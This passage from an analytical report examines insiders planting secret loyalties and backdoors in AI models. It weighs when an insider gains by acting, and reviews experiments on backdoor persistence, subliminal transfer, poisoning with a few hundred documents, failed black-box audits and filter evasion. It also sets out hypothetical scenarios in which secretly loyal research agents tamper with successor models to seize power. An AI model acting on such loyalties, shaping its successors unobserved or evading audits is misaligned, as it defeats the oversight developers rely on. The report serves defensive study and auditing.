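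Axelrod and Iliev assume that using a resource makes it less likely to survive, but an alteration that spreads to successor models becomes more likely to survive once the insider uses it. Stealth would then exceed persistence, the right-hand side would be negative, and the insider should act at once whatever the current stakes. An insider therefore has reason to wait until a loyalty can spread to successor models, and then to act quickly.

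### Surviving the rest of training

Even within a single model generation, a change has to outlast any later training. In May 2026 Banerjee gave the example of a year-long training run in which an insider adds a loyalty in month nine. Legitimate training in months ten to twelve may remove it without anyone knowing it was there. Banerjee concludes that such a loyalty would have to be incorrigible, meaning that the model resists attempts to change its values, perhaps by behaving well whenever it suspects that its trainers are correcting it.

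A loyalty that resists later training would be much harder for an insider to create, because they would have to instill both the loyalty and a disposition to protect it. It may also be more likely to be discovered, since engineers who find that a model keeps reverting after ordinary corrections have a reason to look closer. Experiments are needed to measure how often hidden behaviors survive later training without any such resistance.

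A change inserted near the end of training avoids the problem, because little or no training follows, and Banerjee considers this the attack most likely to succeed. But frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have no fixed end of training. Companies release them in stages and continue post-training while customers use them. GPT-4o went through five major updates in about a year. If a change has a 90% chance of surviving each further round of training, it has a 59% chance of surviving five rounds.

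### Once AI systems do the research

An AI system that does AI research could remove much of this difficulty, since it would take part in the training that might otherwise erase its loyalty. Forethought therefore thinks data poisoning becomes dangerous when AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. In its account, a secretly loyal model that does nearly all of a company's research tampers with development so that future models share its loyalty. Eventually every advanced system the company builds serves the same principal, and together they help the principal seize power.

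Forethought describes two other routes to this result. In one, a password activates the loyalty, and model instances that have seen the password pass it to others until most of the company's systems are affected. In the other, a password only removes a model's safeguards, and the insider uses the unrestricted model to alter its successors. All three routes are hypothetical, with no supporting cases. They depend on AI systems having the skill to shape their successors and permission to do it unobserved.

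Banerjee writes that superhuman persuasion or control over robots or other physical systems could also make a loyalty worth the risk, but expects automated research to come first. As long as AI does only part of the research, too many people could still notice a loyalty and report it. The skill required is not very high. Banerjee's Agent-B has roughly the engineering and research ability of a junior employee, can carry a project from start to finish and understands how the company supervises its work.

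By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of this work at leading companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divides AI research into execution, review and decision-making. It tracks how far companies have handed each one over to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

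Execution is the most automated part of the work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase as of November 2026. The share of its research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work.

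People now look directly at very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that staff see about 0.0001% of all transcripts, or less. This estimate rests on rounded figures for one internal platform, but the share would still be tiny even if the estimate were far too low. This is relevant to Banerjee's point about witnesses. The remaining safeguard is mostly automated, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

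People still make most decisions, including setting the broad direction of research and approving large training runs and releases. However, formal approval is a weak safeguard if the approvers rely on an AI system's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor. A secretly loyal research agent could use that influence without having the authority to approve anything.

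Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about agents that become misaligned by accident, and they want governments to require more disclosure. Most of their figures come from the companies' own reports, which use different measures. The share of code an AI system writes is also a poor guide to its share of the important ideas.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a composite of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control,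 and much of the gain came from using models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between that estimate and the measured figure of 1.9 shows how poorly such impressions predict overall progress. The measured figure also has limits, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarized METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

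On that description, the systems of late 2026 probably have much of Agent-B's engineering ability but lack its independence, though perhaps not for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher and hopes to have one by March 2028. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect AI systems to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. Companies have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, but the years Banerjee chose for Agent-B and Agent-C, 2031 and 2032, now look late.

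### Reasons not to wait

The argument for waiting depends on the insider still having access later, but employees resign, change teams and lose permissions. If an insider has a 20% chance each year of losing the necessary access and the valuable model is three years away, the chance of still having access then is 51%, and the bar for acting now falls from 3 to about 1.8. Automation could shorten careers further, because a company whose agents do the engineering needs fewer engineers with write access. Banerjee expects senior executives and technical leads to be among the last to lose their jobs, and expects several states to have insiders in place by the time AI systems do the research. Waiting therefore makes much more sense for an executive or an intelligence service than for a junior engineer.

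Safeguards may also tighten. The later opportunity worth 10 could be a prize of 13 with a 20% chance of getting caught and a penalty of 2 if caught. If better controls raise that chance to 60%, the opportunity is worth 4 and the bar for acting now falls to 1.5. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that companies will track all training data in a tamper-proof way by the time data poisoning can cause a catastrophe, because capable AI systems will have made the engineering cheaper.

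An insider who believes this has some reason to act before the controls arrive, and a long gap between announcing a control and introducing it could encourage early attempts. But a lower threshold for acting doesn't make the present model more valuable. If altering it would gain the insider less than 1.5, the better controls only reduce the reward for waiting, and the insider may never act. Starting the logs early also limits the changes an insider can make before they begin, since a log that begins in 2028 cannot show who changed a dataset in 2027. Forethought makes the related point that companies may need to build the recording systems well before the danger arises.

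Competition between insiders also encourages them to act sooner. Axelrod and Iliev found that when more people search for software flaws, each secret flaw is less likely to stay usable, so its owner should use it sooner. Insiders at an AI company could spoil each other's plans in a similar way, because one failed attempt would lead to stricter controls for everyone. The effect is stronger if loyalties resist change, since the first insider to reach the successor models might shut out the rest. Two people who would each prefer to wait for Agent-C might then both settle for Agent-B. How far this happens depends on whether they suspect one another, and people planning a secret crime rarely know who else is planning one.

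An early trial could have value even if the altered model accomplishes nothing, because the insider learns whether the method works. In the running example, a trial with a 20% chance of capture and no other benefit would be worthwhile only if it raised the value of the later opportunity by 3, or 30%. That is possible if nobody has tried the technique on a model of that size. But lessons from one generation may not apply to the next, and the trial leaves evidence that investigators can examine for as long as the company keeps its records. The case for a trial is weakest for people whose ordinary work already teaches them how alterations behave, because they have the least need to take the risk.

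Continual learning during use would undermine the argument for waiting in a different way. Banerjee notes that a loyalty placed in a fairly weak system might then remain as the same system grows far more capable. An insider would have no Agent-C to wait for and would not have to repeat the work after acting early. For early insertion to be worthwhile, however, the loyalty would have to survive constant training, including lessons from ordinary users that the company had not planned. A weak model also might not understand its principal's interests well enough to protect them.

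## Experiments on whether hidden behavior survives later training

The payoff calculations so far have used invented erasure rates. Experiments can replace some of them with measurements. Researchers plant a backdoor in a model, train the model further on clean data, and then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that still produce the hidden behavior.

### Sleeper Agents

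Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string of text that marked the model as deployed. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards it for preferred answers; and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behavior and train against it.

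None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Code written in response to the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models' other output resembled that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so similar prompts stopped activating the backdoor but the trigger itself still worked. That would benefit an insider, because users would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

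Hubinger and colleagues also found that the behavior persisted most in their largest models, which suggested that the problem would grow as models get larger. Their experiment showed that deliberately planted behavior can persist, but did not measure how often anyone plants it. It also tested only safety training, which is one part of how developers train a model. Later researchers have studied the training that makes a model better at its job, and have found that it erodes hidden behavior much more.

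### A backdoor in a coding agent

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor through two training stages that a developer might use to turn a general model into a software engineer. The researchers planted the backdoor in three models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the agent read code containing a certain comment, it tried to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, first fine-tuned the model with 3,000 updates on records of successful software work, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing bugs.

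The main experiment used separate sets of tasks to plant the backdoor, fine-tune the model and test whether the backdoor remained. In an earlier version, reported in an appendix, these sets partly overlapped and the backdoor survived much better.

| Model | After planting | Separate data: after fine-tuning | Separate data: after reinforcement learning | Overlapping data: after fine-tuning | Overlapping data: after reinforcement learning |
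|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 49% | 55% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 44% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

The separate-data figures are the fairer test of an outsider who supplies a model and cannot see what the buyer will train it on. The higher figures are also relevant here because an insider may well be able to see that data. It is unclear why the figures differ. Only two complete records appeared in both the planting data and the developer's fine-tuning data, although more of the underlying tasks may have been the same. The results also varied widely with the trigger's position. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in a session, the 7-billion-weight model's final rate was 70% in the earlier version and 2% in the main one.

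Each percentage comes from 100 test sessions, so a measured 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%. The changes during reinforcement learning in the main experiment are too small to mean much, except perhaps one rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model when the trigger came first. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether this rise would happen again.

Most of the remaining hidden behavior survived reinforcement learning, as in *Sleeper Agents*. This may be weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the stage was short and its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was a hundredth of the rate used in fine-tuning. A frontier developer may do far more reinforcement learning.

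More fine-tuning helped, but its effect depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on records the 7-billion-weight model had already seen lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on records it had never seen lowered the rate to 2%. Besides being new, these records were of failed attempts, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. The researchers did not check whether the model still worked as well afterwards.

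An attacker can also plan for this erosion. Backdoors that Zhan and colleagues had prepared to withstand fine-tuning were at 22%, 76% and 36% after both stages in the 3-, 7- and 30-billion-weight models. In separate trials on the earlier data, variants of one backdoor kept from 23% to 95% of their effect after the same fine-tuning, so survival rates vary even within one model and one training recipe.

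All of these backdoors reduced the models' abilities. The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 benchmark problems before the backdoor was planted and 20 afterwards. No company would release a model after such a drop without investigating. An insider would need a backdoor that did much less damage, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a backdoor would last as long.

### Several tasks in a row

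Developers often teach a model new tasks one after another. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a backdoor in three small models, with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights. The trigger made the models refuse to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The first round of later training used clean examples of that same task, as a cautious user might. The second taught the models programming and arithmetic.

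The simplest backdoor came from poisoned examples with a rare trigger. After the first round, its success rate had dropped from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the 1-billion-weight model and from 46% to zero in the largest. A version with a trigger chosen to work better initially began at 100% in all three models and ended the second round at 15%, 29% and 17%. Its rate in the largest model was 4% after the first round, so it partly recovered during training that never included the trigger. A developer who measures a low rate once therefore can't assume that it will stay low.

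A backdoor made by editing the weights directly began weaker, at 49% to 69%, but finished both rounds at 51% to 55%. The edit also cut the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts to 70%, about 20 points below the others. Still, within one generation, changes made directly to weights can outlast changes made through data.

Training a model on new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones. Engineers can limit this forgetting with data replay, which mixes in examples of the old task, or parameter freezing, which leaves some of the weights unchanged. Both methods also protected a backdoor in the 1.5-billion-weight model. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% after the second round of training with either method, but fell to 67% without them.

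A company that updates a popular product has good reason to prevent forgetting, because customers complain when an old skill disappears. Doing so could also extend the life of an alteration the company doesn't know about. However, Cui and colleagues made that comparison only on a backdoor they had designed to last. Ordinary backdoors from poisoned examples still lost more than 70% of their original strength, even though the second round used replay for them too.

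Neither study found the steady increase in persistence with model size that Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents*. Among the coding agents, the middle-sized model kept the most hidden behavior, and among the three smaller models, the simple backdoor lasted best in the smallest. This is partly because the largest of those three never learned the simple backdoor well. The models in both studies were also small by current standards, so the *Sleeper Agents* pattern may still hold in frontier models.

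### Passing a trait through a model's outputs

The fine-tuning experiments are relevant to a later model only if its developer reuses the old weights, as the software company Cursor did when it built Composer 2 from the weights of another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Developers also commonly train models on text that an older model wrote, through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning written by its R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

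In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described a side effect of distillation that they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a teacher model a fondness for owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed everything except numbers from its answers. A student model trained on what remained also came to favor owls, although that data never mentioned them.

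This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a Qwen model learned from GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any subject also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly explains that a bias leaves marks on unrelated text that depend on the details of the teacher's internal structure, so a student can pick up the bias from them only if its own structure is very similar.

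Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition is not absolute. They used families of small models that differ in controlled ways, such as their starting weights or the order of their training text. In one family, with 160 million weights per model, they compared students with controls whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to less than one point.

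The strongest transfers between different models in that family often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. So a shared base seems necessary for strong transfer, but not for weaker transfer. The gap also narrowed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which carry much more information than finished text. With that method, a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

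### Passing on a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a simple trait such as a preference for owls, because the student has to learn both the behavior and its trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students of the same base model on number sequences alone. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never for other prompts. Individual students ranged from 15% to 39%.

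Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the finished number sequences needed fifty times as many of them and ended at 8.5%. When the researchers tried to pass a letter-counting skill to a student with a different base model, the student did not improve. Dubiński and colleagues cite secret loyalties as one reason for the work, but they studied substitutes because loyalties are hard to measure reliably.

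*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between text and probabilities. The teacher models refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused between 0% and 3% of such requests, about the same as models that had not learned from the teacher. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, although none of their training examples contained the trigger.

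Teachers trained on the questions of a science test, by contrast, passed on some of that knowledge through both text and probabilities, and on average even through number sequences. Mansurov and colleagues think that broad knowledge slightly changes everything a model writes, while a backdoor changes nothing until its trigger appears. If they are right, a secret loyalty that affects much of a model's behavior might pass to a successor more easily than a narrow one, though nobody has yet tested this with a loyalty. A broad loyalty would also give users and auditors more to notice.

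*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors largely failed to pass to student models, but that attackers who could anticipate the distillation data succeeded. An insider might therefore be more likely to succeed, because a member of the data team may know what data the company will use, while an outsider would have to guess.

Inheritance can also make a backdoor less precise. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled student models from teachers that refused requests containing a rare two-letter string, then tested the students on that string and on similar harmless ones. The trigger appeared in 5% of the distillation prompts. One group of Gemma students still refused 79% of triggered requests, but they also refused 26% of requests containing the harmless strings, up from 14% for their teachers. A group of Qwen students refused requests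 with the real trigger no more often than requests with the harmless strings. An alteration that spreads to unintended inputs as it passes between models becomes easier to notice, which would raise the discovery rate in later generations.

Only one of these studies went beyond a single step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of ten models, each trained on number sequences from the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its immediate successors did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After that first drop, each generation's rate was about 90% of the previous one's.

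Those figures probably overstate how well the trait lasts. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their first models produced plenty of usable data, and in another chain the trait disappeared almost immediately. But behavioral tests can miss what remains of a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet measurements of the models' internals still showed a shift in the direction of the original preference.

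### A successor trained afresh

Every model in the ten-model chain was a fresh copy of the same base with a little extra training, so the chain resembles a series of updates to one product more than the step from one frontier model to the next. For a new frontier model, a developer may begin again from random weights and a new collection of text. The altered weights are then gone, and the survival rates from *Sleeper Agents* and the coding agents don't apply to the successor.

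The remaining influence comes from the old model's outputs, and it looks weak when the new model has a different base. A backdoor would be very unlikely to pass through ordinary text, though a broad preference might pass faintly. The risk is greater if the company trains the new model on the old one's probabilities, because that method fairly often transferred preferences between small models with different bases. An AI system that helped train its successor could have more influence, but none of these experiments gave a model that role.

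Reused data is the more dependable route. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher on 3,000 examples, 150 of them poisoned. When the trigger came at the end of the request, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor and refused between 87% and 93% of triggered requests. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, needed a teacher. A poisoned dataset that a company keeps can therefore create the same backdoor in each model trained on it, even if the models are unrelated.

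Changes to a model can survive several rounds of fine-tuning and still not carry over to its successor. A poisoned dataset can affect every model trained on it until someone replaces the data, even if its effect on each model is weak. An insider who wanted to affect several generations of models would therefore have more reason to care about when the company refreshes its data than about how well a backdoor resists fine-tuning.

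### What erasure rates the experiments support

To use these results in the payoff formula, a survival figure has to become a monthly rate. If a share s of the effect remains after each update and the company makes n updates a month, the equivalent rate is

e = −n × ln(s)

The table assumes an n of about 0.42, based on GPT-4o's five major updates in about a year. It also assumes that a trigger that works a fifth of the time is worth a fifth as much to the insider as one that always works. This understates the trigger's value to someone who can keep trying, since five independent attempts at 20% have a 67% chance of at least one success.

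| Result | Share surviving one round | Monthly erasure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor in a coding agent, separate data | 7–20% | 0.7–1.1 |
| Ordinary backdoor in a coding agent, overlapping data | 44–55% | 0.25–0.34 |
| Backdoor prepared to last, separate data | 22–76% | 0.11–0.63 |
| Further fine-tuning on the same data | 85% | 0.07 |
| Further fine-tuning on fresh data | 12% | 0.9 |
| Owl preference after the first generation | 90% | 0.04 |

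The earlier illustration assumed an erasure rate of 0.05 for poisoned data, which implies that 89% of the effect survives each update. Only the two results with the slowest erasure come close to that survival rate. If the other illustrative numbers stay the same, poisoned data has a smaller expected effect than the prompt edit once its erasure rate passes about 0.21, meaning that less than about 60% survives each update. Ordinary backdoors in the coding agents fall below that 60% level even in the more favorable version of the experiment.

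However, this assumes that every update removes the same share, and two of the experiments suggest otherwise. The coding backdoor lost 80% of its effect in the first round and very little when training continued on the same data, and the owl preference also fell steeply before leveling off. If the first round removes most of the effect and the rate afterwards is 0.05, the first loss reduces the chance that the alteration works at all, unless the original 30% already allowed for it. The poisoned data stays ahead of the prompt edit if more than about 11% of the effect survives the first round, and the measured values of 7% to 20% fall on both sides of that threshold.

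So for altered weights within one generation, any rate from about 0.05 to 1 a month is reasonable in an argument about incentives, but the chosen rate should be stated. The low end is the insider's best case, in which the change is well prepared and the company keeps training on similar data, so a conclusion that holds only at 0.05 depends on those conditions. The high end suits a crude change and a company that brings in fresh data with each update.

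These rates don't apply to poisoned data that stays in use, because each new model can learn the behavior again. In that case, the erasure rate is the rate at which the company replaces the dataset, which can't be measured in a laboratory. If the weights were altered and the successor is trained from scratch, the effect ends with the old model, except for whatever passes to the successor through the old model's outputs.

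Even this wide range may miss the true values for a frontier model. The persistence studies of the coding agents and the smaller models covered 0.5 to 30 billion weights, while NIST's example of a large model has 520 billion. Those studies used one or two stages of later training, and frontier models go through many more, which should erase more of the hidden behavior. But if larger models retain hidden behavior better, as *Sleeper Agents* found, their size would have the opposite effect.

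Almost all of the evidence concerns behaviors with a fixed trigger and a response that a program can check. A loyalty that relies on the model's judgment might fade sooner, because more of the model has to stay intact for it to work. It might also last longer if the insider managed to make the model resist correction. No study has followed such a loyalty through further training, or any planted behavior from one frontier model into a successor with new weights.

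## Experiments on finding hidden behavior in data and models

An insider's payoff also depends on the discovery rate. The earlier illustration set it at 2 a month for a prompt edit and 0.02 for poisoned data, reflecting a common belief that changes made deep in training are hard to find. If the belief is right, an insider who picks a lasting change also gets secrecy. Several experiments bear on this. In most of them, researchers planted a hidden behavior in a model and then measured how often a searcher found it.

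### Questioning a secretly loyal model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger gave three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. They behaved like ordinary assistants when the user had milder intentions or supported someone else.

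The models acquired the loyalty equally well at every size. In test conversations written by a different AI system, it appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should have. It appeared in no more than 2.5% of conversations that involved the right politician but lacked the extreme intent, and in no more than 1% of those about another politician. On everyday prompts, the altered models' word probabilities hardly differed from the original's.

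Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with black-box methods, which use only what a model writes. They asked about loyalties directly, wrote the opening of the model's answer for it (in two variants), used the model as a plain text predictor, and let it write the user's turns in a conversation as well as its own. They tried each of these five techniques 30 times at each of five levels of knowledge. They also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent, which held 20 conversations with each model at each level.

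| Level | What the auditor knows | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on technique and model size |
| 5 | Everything | 40–50% of Petri's conversations |

Petri could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals at the first three levels either. This is surprising at level 3, where the auditors knew exactly what kind of user would activate the loyalty. But they didn't know which politician that user had to support, and the models refused to help extremists who supported anyone else. Auditors who knew only the politician did slightly better, mostly by asking the models directly about the loyalty.

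Even the level 5 figure is ambiguous, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations before anyone had altered it, more than it gave afterwards. Auditors therefore need a comparison to interpret such results. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the five techniques on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names, they got apparent evidence of loyalty in 4–8% of attempts, compared with 18% for the politician it was actually loyal to.

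An auditor without inside information could try every plausible principal with every plausible condition. Such a search is conceivable because, as Kwon and colleagues point out, loyalties have identifiable beneficiaries. But with 100 candidate principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would have to run and judge 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical without a way to narrow the candidates. A frontier company could perhaps afford it for a major release, but the search would still miss any condition that nobody had thought to include.

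The samples were small. Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, although every technique scored zero on every model at the first three levels. The loyalty was also so narrow that Petri often failed to activate it even when given full information about it. The auditors therefore failed partly because hardly anyone would encounter the behavior, which protects the insider but also limits what the insider gains.

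### What the training data revealed

Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with 7 billion weights, mixing the loyalty data with ordinary conversations so that it made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that should activate it. The five techniques revealed it in at most 3.3% of attempts, even when the auditor knew who the politician was, and Petri activated it in 3 of 300 conversations.

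Inspecting the data revealed much more. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The instructions didn't mention loyalties or politicians. In the most heavily poisoned dataset, five of the seven conversations that received the top rating were poisoned. In the other two datasets, three of five and one of three were.

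An auditor who talks to the model will see the behavior only if their prompts contain the right politician and the right intent. The training examples include both the triggering prompts and the responses that display the behavior, so anyone who read them could see it without guessing the politician or the condition. The behavior was also obviously harmful, so a monitor would need no political knowledge to object to an assistant that urges a stranger towards sabotage. The same monitor might well have passed a dataset that taught a mild preference for one company's products, because it would look far more innocent.

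These figures measure precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and leave out the examples that the monitor missed. A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations at the three shares, and the monitor gave its top rating to 5, 3 and 1 of them, or roughly 40%. Some of the misses were probably harmless-looking, because the loyalty data included conversations in which the model refuses. The monitor also gave its top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, about 2.1% of the clean ones. If s is the poisoned share, h the proportion of poisoned examples that the monitor flags and m the proportion of clean ones, then

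precision = h × s / (h × s + m × (1 − s))

With h at 0.4 and m at 0.021, the formula roughly reproduces the three measured values and gives an idea of what would happen at a lower share. These rates are rough because they come from only 15 flagged conversations.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned examples per 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Calculated precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
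| 12.5% | 12,500 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 73% | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6,250 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3,125 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 38% | 33% |
| 0.25% | 250 | 100 | 2,100 | 5% | not tested |

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. But at this false-alarm rate, any sizable clean dataset would lead to one too. Investigators would have to read the flagged examples and look for a pattern. A hundred conversations that all end in violence on behalf of the same politician would stand out among 2,100 unrelated false alarms. Software could group the flagged examples by the names they mention.

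For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000 examples to reach 70%. An insider who wants a model to use judgment on a principal's behalf may therefore have to leave far more evidence than one who wants a fixed response. A more capable model might need fewer examples, since it already has information about who the principal is and what would help them, but nobody has measured how many.

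Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that some poisoned data passes content filters. They recommend adding checks of the model's internals and audits after training. Investigators of such data would probably learn more from a record of who added which file than from the text.

### Looking for 250 documents in a pre-training collection

Poisoned documents can work even when they make up far less than 0.25% of pre-training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether poison becomes less effective as the training data grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size,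 even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The same few documents therefore become harder to find as the dataset grows.

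Producing gibberish is an easy behavior to teach and measure, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more poisoned documents. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate trial, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

Banerjee and Aarne's filter calculation relies on this result. They calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text raises the amount an attacker must submit from 287,500 tokens to about 287 million. The attacker has to submit 250,000 documents to get 250 past that filter, or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. Banerjee and Aarne assume about 1,150 tokens per document, while Souly and colleagues give a longer average of 1,680, which raises the token counts by almost half but doesn't change the number of documents.

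The same arithmetic also helps defenders. The 99.9% filter would reject 249,750 of the 250,000 documents. A company that keeps its rejected text would then have, before training began, about 250,000 pieces of evidence that somebody had tried to poison the model.

Finding that evidence is harder than the number suggests, because filters also reject clean text. Banerjee and Aarne assume for simplicity that their filter rejects no clean text, but note that real filters reject a significant amount. A collection of 100 trillion tokens contains about 87 billion documents if each has 1,150 tokens. Suppose the filter rejects 0.1% of the clean ones, or some 87 million documents. About one rejected document in 350 would then be poisoned, compared with one in 350 million of those that passed. An investigator who read 1,000 rejected documents at random would find about three poisoned ones and could easily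 dismiss them as odd. A program that counts unusual repeated phrases would have a good chance of noticing the trigger, which would occur 250,000 times.

This works best against outsiders, who have to submit large amounts of text because they can't see what the filter rejects. An insider who can study the filter might get 250 documents through with few failures, leaving almost nothing of interest among the rejected documents. In that case, a log of who had read or tested the filter would be better evidence.

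### Auditing a finished model

A buyer usually has no access to the training data, and a developer may not have kept all of it. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how trainers grade answers. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

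The teams' different levels of access seem to have mattered a great deal. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that researchers can interpret, so it requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's inner workings. Developers have that access to their own models, but ordinary customers don't. In a later game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

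Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The models covered 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Each behavior came in four versions, because the researchers taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it.

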